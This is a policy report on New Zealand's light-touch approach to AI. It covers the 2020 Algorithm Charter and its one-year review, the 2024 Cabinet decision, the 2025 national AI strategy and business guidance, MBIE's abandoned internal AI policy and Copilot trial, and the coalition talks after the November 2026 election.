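# New Zealand's Light-Touch AI Policy and Its Small AI Safety Community

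## Background: who decides AI policy in New Zealand

New Zealand has no law specifically about artificial intelligence. The government relies on general laws about privacy, consumer protection and human rights, and on a voluntary charter for public agencies that use algorithms. It also has a national strategy from July 2025 that urges businesses to adopt AI, nearly all of which is built in other countries. The government calls this approach light-touch, meaning that it prefers to use existing laws and adds rules only when it sees a need.

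The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote the strategy. The Cabinet paper behind it, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), describes uneven adoption of AI and low trust in it. By 2024 many larger firms used some form of AI, while 68 percent of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in it. An Ipsos poll that year ranked New Zealand second among 32 countries for concern about AI products and services. The paper also includes a comment from the Privacy Commissioner, who cited a survey of 47 countries in which New Zealanders were the least likely to show high acceptance of AI. Four out of five of them did not think current AI regulation was adequate. The adoption figures are two years old, and use is probably higher now.

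Only a handful of people in New Zealand work on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Much of the public worry about AI concerns present harms, such as a teenager using an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate and passing it around the school. Catastrophic risks include someone with little training in biology following an AI model's instructions to make a new pathogen and starting a pandemic. A court can punish whoever made the fake image and order its removal, but a remedy would do very little good after a pandemic. People worried about this risk therefore mostly want someone to test and restrict the models beforehand. The companies best placed to do so are nearly all American or Chinese.

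In New Zealand, both problems are called "AI safety". Judith Collins, then the minister responsible for science and technology, used the word both ways in MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Cabinet paper that first set out the light-touch policy. When discussing public services, she used "safe" to refer to privacy, security, bias and the risk that an inaccurate system makes a service fail. When discussing foreign affairs, she used "AI safety" for the subject of international summits, including one that South Korea had just hosted, where governments discussed the most capable models.

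The two kinds are also mixed in public debate. In September 2026, as other countries argued over whether to slow AI down, a group of New Zealand academics called for a national AI office. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, reported that they thought a global pact to restrain AI would be hard to secure and cited deepfakes and discrimination as immediate harms. Anyone counting New Zealand's AI safety work has to check which kind each item is.

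### The institutions

Parliament has a single chamber and a three-year term. Under mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), the voting system, each voter votes once for a party and once for a local candidate, and the party vote largely decides how many seats each party gets. One party seldom wins a majority, so governments are usually coalitions. But because there is no upper house, a coalition that holds together can pass a law quickly. The lack of an AI statute is therefore a choice by successive governments, and Cabinet ministers gave their reasons in writing in 2024.

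No single minister or agency is in charge of AI. MBIE handles the economic side: it advises on business policy, wrote the national strategy and publishes voluntary guidance for firms. In *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, Pennington (2026) reported from official documents that the ministry dropped work on an AI policy in March 2026, apparently one for its own staff. MBIE did not tell staff that it had stopped, although it had asked for their comments and they had raised concerns about governance, risk assessment and Māori data sovereignty (the claim that Māori should have authority over data about them).

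The Government Chief Digital Officer is responsible for AI in the public service, helping agencies adopt it and managing the risks across the system. On 1 April 2026 the government moved the role's functions from the Department of Internal Affairs to a new Government Digital Delivery Agency within the Public Service Commission. The head of that agency also holds the Chief Digital Officer title, according to Mitchell's *New Government Digital Delivery Agency to cut NZD spending* (2026). On 11 November the Commission proposed cutting the agency's permanent roles from 158, of which 24 were vacant, to 113, and having it advise other agencies instead of delivering digital services itself. Those figures come from the public servants' union, as reported in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026). In May the government had already announced that 8,700 jobs would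 go across the public sector. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), based on 16 official documents, found that this plan depends on agencies using AI much more.

The Government Chief Data Steward at Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, is responsible for the Algorithm Charter, the voluntary commitment from 2020. Two other departments deal with risks that cross borders. Under the 2024 Cabinet paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade advises on which international AI initiatives to join, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet coordinates national-security work on sensitive technologies, including AI. Collins proposed that coordination between all these agencies also be "light-touch".

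The Privacy Commissioner, one of the two regulators that matter most, is independent of ministers. The Commissioner oversees the Privacy Act and comments on government proposals, but Cabinet does not have to act on those comments. In 2024 the Commissioner agreed that the country did not yet need an AI law, but warned that the government's programme would take too long and that firms were making decisions without clear guidance. According to the Cabinet committee's minute, ministers "noted" these concerns and agencies "may consider" how existing rules apply to AI. A year later the Commissioner was still waiting for an analysis of where those rules work and where they fall short.

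The Commerce Commission enforces competition and consumer law. In November 2026 it issued guidance on how the Fair Trading Act 1986 and the Commerce Act 1986 apply to businesses that use AI. Its deputy chair, Anne Callinan, told firms that they remain accountable whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026). She added that the commission focuses on AI's effects on consumers and markets and is not trying to regulate the technology itself. Other regulators take a similar approach. Each applies the law it already enforces to AI, and none is responsible for examining AI models themselves.

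### Te Tiriti o Waitangi

Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi, is an agreement that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. In the English text the chiefs cede sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which most of them signed, they grant the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and keep full authority over their lands, villages and *taonga* (treasured things). Many Māori argue that data about them is also a taonga, which is why the Treaty comes up in debates about AI. Politicians disagree about how much force it should have in policy. Courts mostly apply the Treaty where Parliament has written it into a statute, and the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached it, can usually only make recommendations. ACT, one of the governing parties, campaigned this year on "winding up" the tribunal, while the small Opportunity Party, whose votes the government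 now needs, has made leaving it alone a non-negotiable condition (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*). Official papers on algorithms and AI have become steadily less definite about the Treaty. In 2018 officials wrote that agencies should build a Māori perspective into their algorithms as part of a "Treaty-based partnership". In 2024 Collins wrote that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations arising from AI. The 2025 Cabinet paper has no section on the Treaty.

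### From the 2018 stocktake to the 2025 strategy

New Zealand's AI policy began with a review of the government's own algorithms. In 2018 two ministers asked officials to find out which algorithms government agencies were using, and Stats NZ published its *Algorithm assessment report* (2018) that October. Officials sent a standard set of questions to 14 agencies. They focused on "operational" algorithms, which make or materially inform decisions that significantly affect people. Examples include tools that sort visa applications or estimate a prisoner's risk of reconviction. The officials concluded that humans still reviewed and decided almost all significant cases, but this conclusion depends on the accuracy of the agencies' own accounts.

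The Algorithm Charter followed in July 2020. Twenty-one agencies signed at the launch, according to *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter* (Bushell-Embling, 2020), and data.govt.nz's *Government algorithm transparency and accountability* lists 29 signatories as of July 2023. The Charter commits them to openness about how they use algorithms, but it has no enforcement mechanism.

Generative AI then shifted the policy discussion from the state's use of algorithms to everyone's. On 24 July 2023 the Labour government's Cabinet told MBIE and other agencies to report back by early 2024 on a cross-agency AI programme. Labour lost the election that October, and the work passed to a coalition of the centre-right National Party, ACT and New Zealand First.

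That coalition took the central decision on 26 June 2024, when the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee considered Collins's paper. MBIE published the paper on 25 July and dates Cabinet's agreement to that month. Ministers agreed to take a "proportionate and risk-based approach" to regulating AI where needed, and to prefer existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act. Collins's paper used the phrase "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based". The now familiar phrase, "light touch, principle-based", came a year later from Shane Reti, the next science and technology minister.

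The change in wording may matter. A risk-based approach suggests stricter treatment for more dangerous uses, so someone has to work out which uses those are. A principles-based approach can rely on general laws that apply to any technology. However, Reti's paper kept open the option of updating laws in response to evidence, including to add "guardrails", so the two positions are closer than their labels suggest.

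Reti took that paper to Cabinet in June 2025 and told colleagues that New Zealand was the only country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, without an AI strategy. *New Zealand's AI Strategy* (MBIE, 2025) appeared in July and deliberately favours adopting AI over building the underlying models.

Since then, Labour has been the main challenger to the approach in Parliament. In September 2026 it promised to set up an AI office if it won the coming election (RNZ, *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected*, 2026).

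### The election of 7 November 2026

The three-party governing coalition ended with 65 seats, one short of a majority, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Preliminary results had given it a majority of two seats, but it lost that majority when the final count on 27 November added the special votes, which include those from overseas and tend to lean left. National has 40 of the coalition's seats, and Labour won 36. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori cannot form a government even with Opportunity's help. The new Parliament has 130 seats, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). It usually has 120, but National won more local seats than its share of the party vote entitled it to, and under MMP a party keeps such extra seats.

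Christopher Luxon, the National leader and caretaker prime minister, needs Opportunity to form a government, though he repeatedly ruled out working with the centrist party during the campaign. He met its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November, and his office called the meeting constructive. Wong wants the Waitangi Tribunal protected and has said that Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, must not be foreign minister. Peters's party has ruled out working with Opportunity. David Seymour of ACT wants one agreement among all four parties by Christmas. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government unlikely before the new year because the 2023 talks, which involved one party fewer, took three weeks from the final result. If the talks fail, another election is possible.

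As of 6 December 2026 the talks were continuing, with no deadline. Recounts in two close electorates had changed nothing, and the Electoral Commission expected to formally return the result the next day. Five ministers were about to leave office, including Paul Goldsmith, who held the digitising government portfolio, which covers AI in the public service. Erica Stanford was to take over the portfolio as acting minister on 9 December. Acting ministers can run day-to-day business but cannot introduce or change policy, as Oliver (2026) explains in *Luxon appoints Luxon as caretaker finance minister (among other appointments)*. The 2024 decision and the 2025 strategy therefore remain government policy until a new government takes office.

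## The Algorithm Charter of 2020 and how agencies have kept it

The Algorithm Charter is the most specific promise the New Zealand government has made about its own use of AI. It dates from July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and grew out of the 2018 stocktake of government algorithms. Each agency's chief executive, chief privacy officer and senior manager responsible for algorithms sign it.

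### What the signatories promise

The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) does not define "algorithm". Its drafters left the word open on purpose, reasoning that how much harm a tool can do depends little on how advanced it is. A one-line rule that stops people's benefits could hurt more people than a neural network that sorts a ministry's mail. Signatories agree to focus on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences, and on those that would do a lot of damage if they went wrong, particularly to vulnerable communities. One advantage of leaving the word open is that the Charter covers today's chatbots without being amended.

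There are six commitments:

- Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
- Partnership: build a *te ao Māori* perspective (a Māori view of the world) into algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty.
- People: identify and consult the people and communities an algorithm affects.
- Data: understand the limits of the data, and identify and manage bias.
- Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers review algorithms regularly for unintended consequences, and act on the results.
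- Human oversight: name a contact for public inquiries, give people a way to challenge decisions, and explain what part humans play in them.

Some of the charter's commitments are weaker than their headings suggest. "Human oversight" does not require an agency to have a human make a decision, or even check it. Under "transparency", an agency's explanation "may include" plain-English documentation but does not have to. Māori critics found the partnership commitment too vague to protect them, and the drafters left out Māori data sovereignty, reserving it for separate work.

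### Which algorithms count

Agencies use so many automated rules that the drafters thought it would be impossible to apply the Charter to all of them. Each agency therefore rates its own algorithms on the likelihood of an unintended bad outcome (improbable, occasional or probable) and the impact of that outcome (low, moderate or high). "Probable" means the outcome happens often in normal operation. Together, the two ratings give an overall risk rating. The agency "could" apply the Charter if the risk is low, "should" if it is moderate, and "must" if it is high.

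Suppose the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, built a tool that scores 100,000 claims a year and flags 2,000 for fraud investigation, of which 1,200 turn out to be honest. The unintended outcome, an investigation of an honest person, would happen about five times every working day, so it is probable. If the ministry stops payments while it investigates, some of those people will miss their rent, so the impact is high. This combination gets the highest risk rating in the matrix, and the ministry must apply the Charter. It would have to explain publicly how the tool informs decisions, consult people on benefits, check whether the tool flags some groups unfairly, get it peer reviewed and give claimants a way to contest the result.

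A manager who wanted a lower rating could probably get one. If a caseworker reads every flag before anyone contacts the claimant, the manager could count only wrongly stopped payments as the bad outcome and call those improbable. The manager could also use the definitions of impact, which overlap. Low impact means isolated "and/or" not serious, and high impact means widespread "and/or" serious, so a mistake that ruins three families a year fits both because it is isolated but serious.

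The example may soon become real. At the end of May 2026 Parliament passed the Social Security Modernisation Bill under urgency, and the public servants' union, PSA (2026), said it would make automated decisions on benefits possible. The union has an interest in the matter because it is fighting the government's job cuts. But it could also cite a report by the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, that used Robodebt, Australia's disastrous automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, as a warning. Whatever safeguards the new law has, the Charter adds only what the ministry's own risk rating requires.

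### How the draft changed

Officials at Stats NZ proposed a voluntary charter in June 2019 and later modelled it on an existing charter about making government services accessible. James Shaw, the statistics minister, opened public consultation on a draft that October. The draft applied only to "operational" algorithms, the kind the 2018 stocktake had looked at.

Stats NZ's *Report to the Minister of Statistics* (2020) summarises the consultation's 34 submissions, 22 of them from organisations. About two thirds called a charter an important step forward, though 14 submitters thought that trust in government would require more than a charter. Nine wanted it to extend beyond operational algorithms to others, including those used for policy and research, and three preferred the narrower scope. Before the consultation, some agencies had said that a voluntary charter did not go far enough, while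 others worried that it would stifle innovation.

Ten submitters wanted a body to advise or oversee agencies. The University of Otago made the most detailed proposal, for a new regulator that would write guidance, review agencies' evaluations of their own tools, keep a register of government algorithms, report on them every year and monitor their effects.

Officials decided against it. They explained that in New Zealand's devolved public service, each chief executive answers for the agency's decisions, whether or not an algorithm is involved. People can already complain to the agency, to the Ombudsman about official conduct, or to the Privacy Commissioner about personal information. Officials did add the contact point and the channel for appeals. Their reasoning holds up for someone who knows that an algorithm affected their case, but it is less convincing for the honest claimant in the example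 above, who might never learn why the ministry picked that claim.

In February 2020 the officials recommended a compromise on scope. Signatories would apply the Charter to every new algorithm from the day they signed, and to every existing one after five years. The Chief Data Steward would publish a list of new algorithms each quarter. Some of the agencies that hold the most data had already objected to the cost of reviewing their existing systems, and Stats NZ warned that a wider scope might put agencies off signing.

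The text that the government launched in July replaced the February version's five-year timetable with the risk matrix. Under that timetable, the launch signatories would have had to bring all their algorithms under the Charter by July 2025. The final text is broader in one respect, because it no longer mentions AI as an exception. The February version had set aside AI, along with Māori data sovereignty, as too complex for the Charter to deal with fully.

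Six more agencies had joined the original 21 by the end of 2021. The web version of the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* listed 29 in June 2023, including the police, the Defence Force, Inland Revenue and MBIE. That list does not include Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, or the two intelligence agencies, whose heads had told Stats NZ that their own inspector-general gave them enough oversight. Mergers between agencies may have changed the number since.

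The Charter does not cover private firms. *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, points out that the government set up no new authority to monitor the agencies that signed, and left them to judge which tools the Charter covers. An agency that ignores its commitments faces no penalty. Campaigners for binding rules want a statute to fill these gaps.

### The review after one year

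The Charter was due for review after twelve months. Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry, which delivered the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* in December 2021. Two consultants interviewed officials at the 14 agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms, as well as ten outside experts, including Colin Gavaghan of the University of Otago. They also sent questionnaires to other agencies and read published and internal documents. Stats NZ excluded several questions from the review: the wording of the Charter, whether it should stay voluntary, whether it should extend to private firms, and what it had achieved for the public. The review is therefore mostly a record of what agencies said they had done.

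Support for the Charter was almost universal. Only one expert was more critical, objecting to vague wording and a lack of accountability. But supporters had so far had to do very little. Most agencies had listed their algorithms and rated the risks, but few had applied particular commitments to particular algorithms. They had yet to do most of the harder work, such as finding and managing bias. No agency complained that the Charter was stifling innovation, which the consultants put down partly to how early it was.

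One heavy user of algorithms had refused to sign because it feared it could not afford to comply. The consultants thought it had probably overestimated the work, but an agency that takes the commitments literally and expects them to be expensive may understand them better than some that signed. The review does not name the agency. Of the 14 agencies interviewed, only the Customs Service is missing from the 2023 list of signatories.

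Agencies also changed some of their practices. The Ministry of Justice put up a web page listing each of its operational algorithms, with its purpose, users and risk rating. The police commissioned and published a stocktake. Some agencies chose simpler, less accurate models because people could understand them better. The consultants could not always tell whether the Charter had caused such changes, since agencies were adopting several other data-ethics frameworks at the same time.

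The matrix fared worst. Most agencies found it simplistic, and some had replaced it with their own tools. Some said it was too easy to "game" because each agency assesses itself. When agencies compared case studies, some thought the agency responsible for one important algorithm had rated its risk too low, so the weakness in the benefit example had already appeared in practice.

The outside experts also worried about human oversight, citing research that shows people who check a computer's recommendations tend to grow complacent and rely on it too much.

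The Year 1 Review ends with 24 suggested improvements, called "considerations". The consultants scored each from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease, with 5 the most important or easiest. The table lists six of them and shows where each falls in the three-phase plan that the government drew up in response.

| Suggestion | Importance | Ease | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network for agencies to share examples and problems | 5 | 4 | Phase 1 |
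| A more detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 | Phase 1 |
| New forms of citizen participation | 4 | 2 | Phase 2, possible |
| A public register of algorithms, updated yearly | 4 | 2 | Phase 3, possible |
| An oversight body | 4 | 1 | Phase 3, possible |
| Non-binding audits of compliance | 3 | 1 | Phase 3, possible |

Only the oversight body and the audits got the lowest score for ease. The New Zealand Government's plan, last updated in December 2023, lists both among the things that phase 3 "may include", because officials wanted time to work out the benefits and the cost. The plan leaves everything that would let an outsider check on an agency until last, though it makes sense to start with the easy items.

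### Impact assessments, and the Canadian model

Phase 1 did produce a better process than the matrix. An agency now starts with a short questionnaire to establish how risky an algorithm is and, if the risk is high, does a full Algorithm Impact Assessment. The questionnaire in Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment User Guide* has 12 parts, covering matters such as governance, bias, partnership with Māori, security, and how the agency bought or built the system and will monitor it. The guide also helps officials find ways to reduce the risks they identify.

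For the benefit tool, the ministry would have to write down its reasons instead of picking a box on a grid, so others could dispute them. However, the ministry still fills in the form itself, and outsiders can dispute only what they can see.

Taylor Fry had suggested Canada's assessment tool as a template. The tool is part of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is mandatory for federal departments and sorts automated systems into four levels of impact, with more requirements at higher levels. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, which compares New Zealand's approach with Canada's, notes that low-impact algorithms in Canada may run without direct human involvement. The Directive also sets out which levels need peer review and who is qualified to do it, with more expertise required as the potential impact grows.

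New Zealand agencies use a risk rating to decide whether the Charter's six commitments apply, while Canadian departments use one to determine how much they have to do. The Charter requires peer review of the benefit tool but doesn't specify who the reviewers should be, so the ministry could choose another of its own teams. Under a Canadian-style rule, the tool's impact level would determine who should review it.

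The Charter goes further than Canada's Directive on public involvement. Signatories commit to engaging with the communities an algorithm affects, while Canadian departments have to do so only if the impact assessment shows a need. The same comparison attributes this difference to purpose, since people generally saw the Charter as a way to build public trust, while the Directive is a way to control impact. That seems right, and it would explain why the New Zealand reviewers asked so much about public perception and so little about results.

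### The Public Service AI Framework

On 30 January 2025, Paul James, then the Government Chief Digital Officer, launched the Public Service AI Framework (Department of Internal Affairs, *Public Service AI Framework*, 2025). It is meant to help agencies adopt AI safely. Like the Charter, it has no legal force (DLA Piper, *New Zealand’s Public Service AI Framework*, 2025).

The Framework has five principles, based on the OECD's. *Release of Public Sector AI Framework*, by another law firm, Russell McVeagh, summarises them as inclusive and sustainable development, human-centred values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Agencies are only "encouraged" to align with them, according to the New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI Framework*, which now places the Framework within the national AI strategy. The emphasis has moved towards using more AI. The New Zealand Government's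 *Public Service AI work programme to 2027* includes plans for agreements with suppliers to boost adoption, training for executives and an event to showcase leading agencies' AI projects.

The Framework did not replace the Charter, which is the responsibility of a different official, the Chief Data Steward. Agencies that want to follow both have to work out for themselves how they fit together. Inland Revenue's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, a page the tax department updated in November 2025, describes a governance programme that includes the Charter's commitments, then AI governance activities that follow the Chief Digital Officer's guidance and the 2024 Cabinet paper.

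The whitepaper *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery* criticises the arrangement because the guidance documents overlap heavily, yet each leaves out useful parts of the other, so officials have to interpret the guidance twice. A related analysis, *The GCDO’s PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, adds that the Framework helps an agency devise an AI strategy but doesn't specify how to carry it out. The Chief Digital Officer's separate guidance on generative AI is more practical, but takes too little from the Charter. An official deciding whether the benefit tool is acceptable would get more help from the 2020 Charter and its questionnaires than from the Framework.

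### MBIE drops its AI policy

MBIE, which includes Immigration New Zealand, the agency that decides visa applications, has signed the Charter. Pennington reported, from official documents and the PSA's account, that the ministry gave the union a day's notice before switching on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in May 2025. MBIE has disclosed that the staff working on the national AI strategy got licences at about that time, and that it encouraged them to use Copilot to compare documents, summarise content and rewrite text. They also received guidance in line with the ministry's existing policy on acceptable IT use.

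Around then, a new internal AI Council told the ministry to write a policy on responsible use of AI. A group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on it. Consultation ran from December to late January, over the summer holidays, and still drew almost 90 submissions from staff and the union. The submissions, which an internal memo described as useful, raised concerns about how the ministry would assess risks and approve uses, what training people would get, and "the lack of consideration" of Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty.

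In March 2026 MBIE stopped work on the policy. In the documents, it explained that it wanted to "normalise" the use of AI and manage it through its existing technology oversight. The ministry repeated this to RNZ on 3 December. The union said it had heard nothing since contributing in January.

The explanation is partly reasonable. Staff already have rules about privacy, security and records, and the government makes the same argument for the whole country in its light-touch policy. But the people who would have to work under those rules had just pointed out what they thought was missing, and they got no reply. Other agencies have written a policy. The Ministry for the Environment's *MfE Artificial Intelligence AI Use Policy* bans staff from entering personal information into AI tools, requires them to check the answers for errors and bias, and tells them to engage with Treaty partners when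 Māori data or interests are involved.

MBIE also ran a trial that March, in which seven people used Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. A joint study by the ministry and Victoria University found large gains in efficiency, but also that the model made things up and sometimes covered matters outside a minister's portfolio. Most staff who reviewed the drafts accepted the first version or made only minor edits, which the study noted "increases the risk of hallucination or policy drift". Yet it relied on the "current robust human review step" to limit that risk. That reliance is hard to reconcile with such light editing, and together they look a lot like the complacency that experts had described to Taylor Fry five years earlier. The trial was very small, but the letters would go out in a minister's name.

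The study recommended that new staff go without AI for six months so they learn the work first. It also recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within one to two years, and considering it for briefings and drafts of Cabinet papers. The ministry told RNZ that these were not its recommendations, and did not say whether it had accepted them. It has since begun early testing on ministerial letters of AI agents, which can carry out several steps without a person prompting each one.

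None of this clearly breaches the Charter, which does not require agencies to have an AI policy. The ministry could plausibly rate letter-drafting as low risk, which would make the commitments optional.

### Whether anyone checks

Stats NZ introduced the Charter but has no formal role in overseeing compliance, and nobody appears to have published an audit across government. The available evidence comes mostly from agencies' web pages and from individual requests under the Official Information Act 1982. The Ministry for the Environment's *This request and release is about Algorithm Charter of Aotearoa, New Zealand* (2024) describes a request for any reports on how an agency had met the transparency and partnership commitments. The land information agency, LINZ, answered a similar request with details of its current procedure and its plans for algorithms. These answers are agencies' descriptions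 of their own conduct, and nobody has collected them for all 29 signatories.

The whitepaper *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery* takes a more hopeful view of that Act. It argues that the right basic legislation already exists for the government's own AI, and that the Act sets an adequate minimum for transparency about automated decisions with a serious impact. The Act entitles people to ask for the reasons behind an official decision about them, which a voluntary charter cannot guarantee. But someone has to think to ask, and then wait for the agency to reply. MBIE took more than 100 working days to release the papers about its abandoned AI policy, which Pennington said was five times longer than it should have taken.

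## The case for light-touch policy: the 2025 national AI strategy

The Algorithm Charter covers public agencies' use of algorithms. The main documents for private firms are the national AI strategy and voluntary guidance, which MBIE published together on 8 July 2025. Both rest on an argument that Judith Collins had put to Cabinet a year earlier and that National and ACT were still making during the 2026 election campaign.

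### Collins's argument to Cabinet

The case for light-touch policy is roughly that AI could make New Zealand firms and agencies more productive, but they are slow to adopt it, partly because they don't know what rules are coming. If the government wrote detailed rules now, it would have to guess how people will use the technology and what will go wrong, and it would often guess badly. Laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already apply, whatever technology a firm uses. On this view, the government should encourage firms to use AI, watch what other countries do, and change a law when a real problem appears.

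In the 2024 Cabinet paper, which MBIE later published, Collins wrote that ministers should consider intervening only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks". She argued that rules aimed at "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" could cover too much and hurt productivity. If intervention was needed, she preferred tools that officials can change quickly, such as voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements. An audit requirement could be quite demanding, so the policy leaves more room for rules than "light-touch" suggests. But Collins did not define an acute risk or make anyone responsible for identifying one.

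This approach was coalition policy, not National's alone. According to the minute that MBIE released, ministers from all three coalition parties, including Winston Peters and David Seymour, attended the committee meeting that agreed to it.

Collins was blunter in an interview that a columnist quoted in the NZ Herald, saying that regulating AI is "like trying to stop the wind blowing". But the building code requires houses to withstand wind, and AI rules could similarly limit harm without stopping the technology. Harvey (2024), a retired judge, argued more carefully in a *New Zealand Listener* column, *Applying Intelligence to AI*, that a proper set of rules would be hard to design because digital technology changes constantly, AI more than most.

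### Low productivity and low uptake

New Zealanders produce less in an hour of work than Australians do, and governments have worried about this for decades. MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers AI as part of the answer but contains no productivity statistics. In the foreword, Reti cites a Microsoft estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. Otherwise MBIE relies mostly on examples. In one, Aimer Farming uses five-second phone videos to estimate how much grass is in a paddock, which saves a farmer three to four hours of work a week.

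MBIE argues that too few firms are getting such gains. Among larger businesses, 67 percent used some form of AI in 2024, up from 48 percent a year earlier. But 68 percent of New Zealand's small and medium firms said they were not planning to adopt AI, compared with 38 percent in Australia.

The law firm Buddle Findlay had criticised Collins's 2024 paper for citing no overseas surveys to show that New Zealand lagged. The Australian figure provides a comparison, but the two figures come from different surveys with different questions, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger than 30 points.

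The evidence that government support would help is weaker. MBIE claims that countries with clear AI strategies "consistently outperform" those with fragmented or restrictive approaches, and cites an American analysis that sorts national strategies into clusters. Even if the pattern holds, it would not show that the strategies caused the better performance, because rich countries with capable governments are more likely both to publish a strategy and to use AI well.

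### Four barriers and four actions

MBIE names four things that stop firms from adopting AI, and sets an action against each.

| Barrier | Evidence in the strategy | Government's action |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | No figures | A commitment to stable, light-touch policy |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Businesses' concerns about privacy, security and ethics in a 2024 survey | Voluntary guidance for businesses |
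| Poor understanding of AI's value | 97 percent of workers had heard of AI, but 34 percent could clearly explain it | Publishing the strategy |
| Lack of skills | 43 percent of non-users gave lack of expertise as their main reason | University courses, companies' own training schemes, and mentors for small firms |

Some of these actions have little substance. A plumbing firm owner who doesn't see how AI would help the business is unlikely to learn that from a government strategy. For skills, MBIE points to $388 million in the 2025 Budget for tuition subsidies, science and technology subjects, and enrolments, but describes none of it as reserved for AI. The mentoring is more practical. MBIE was helping business mentors and regional advisers, who together support more than 5,000 businesses a year, prepare to advise on AI.

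Regulatory uncertainty matters most to the case for light-touch policy, but the strategy gives no figures for it. Collins's paper did cite a 2021 survey in which only 28 percent of businesses agreed that they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications. In another survey it cited, 78 percent of small businesses were concerned that AI was outpacing regulation. These findings are odd support for fewer rules, because firms that don't understand the law need someone to explain it, and firms that think regulation has fallen behind may well want more of it.

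### Why adopt foreign models

MBIE argues against building large general-purpose models in New Zealand because of the scale required. Developing one often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires huge datasets, most of which large technology companies control. Those companies can spread the cost over customers around the world. The New Zealand government spends $1.2 billion a year on all science, innovation and technology. A single $300 million model would take a quarter of that and would probably be out of date within a year.

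Firms that adopt foreign models can get the benefits sooner and spend their money adapting the tools to local needs. MBIE wants them to become "sophisticated adopters" who can also build specialised products in areas such as farming and health. Toku, for example, already uses AI to find signs of heart and kidney disease in eye scans, and clinics in four countries use its technology. The government also supports research and development through a 15 percent tax credit, and MBIE estimates total spending on approved AI-related projects since 2019 at $611 million.

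The choice to use foreign AI models rather than build one is the most convincing part of the strategy. It does leave New Zealand dependent on foreign companies for something its hospitals and banks may come to need, and MBIE mentions this dependence only in passing, when discussing foreign investment and research. But an expensive local model that was much worse than the American ones would not remove the dependence, because most firms would keep using the American ones.

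The case for adopting AI doesn't determine how strictly to regulate it, though. Germany or Singapore could set strict or loose rules for hospitals that use AI, wherever the hospitals bought the software.

### What "principles-based" means in practice

The principles are the OECD's five, which the Public Service AI Framework also uses. New Zealand has promised to promote them, and the OECD reviews countries' progress, but nobody can enforce them. MBIE states that adopting them requires no regulation beyond existing law.

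Suppose a bank uses an AI model to turn down a loan application. Under the OECD's transparency principle, the bank should tell the applicant that it used AI and explain the decision in terms she can follow. If the bank refuses, she cannot sue it for breaching the principle. She has to find a law that covers her complaint, such as the Privacy Act, which lets her ask for the information the bank holds about her.

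The government has said it will update existing law "as and when needed", either to help innovation or to deal with new risks. The strategy has no timetable for checking whether an update is needed and gives nobody the job of deciding. In practice, a minister has to notice a problem with the law and find time in Parliament to fix it.

The guidance MBIE released the same day keeps Cabinet's older wording, a "proportionate risk based approach". MBIE asks firms to treat risks according to their likelihood, size and context, but leaves each firm to assess these itself.

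### What the guidance asks of a firm

MBIE's *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* (2025) is for every business, from sole traders to large companies, and is mostly about using AI rather than building it. It has three layers: understanding why the business wants AI, getting its ordinary processes in order, then dealing with the problems particular to AI.

A property manager with six staff who wants software to rank rental applications should start by deciding what the software is for, checking that this is lawful and weighing the costs against the benefits. MBIE suggests testing a system in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real operations. Next, she should put someone in charge, identify the laws that apply, assess the risks and keep records. She should also consider the supplier, cybersecurity, privacy, staff training, and how to tell applicants about the software and handle their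 complaints. Finally, she should ask whether the system's data suits the purpose and came from a lawful source, how well the model works, and where a person should review its rankings.

That advice is sensible, and a careful manager who followed it would probably avoid the worst mistakes. MBIE also asks firms to respect Māori language, imagery, knowledge, data and *tikanga* (customary law and practice). But a business "can decide the extent to which" each part of the guidance matters to it. The manager could legally ignore the whole document, as long as she obeyed the Privacy Act, the Human Rights Act and the other statutes that already apply.

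The guidance is easier for a large firm to follow. MBIE lists eight kinds of expertise that could help, including security, data science, law and communications, but the property manager has fewer than eight staff. MBIE acknowledges that in a small firm, AI may be only part of one person's job. The web version, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence guidance for businesses*, says that being responsible mostly means using processes firms may already have.

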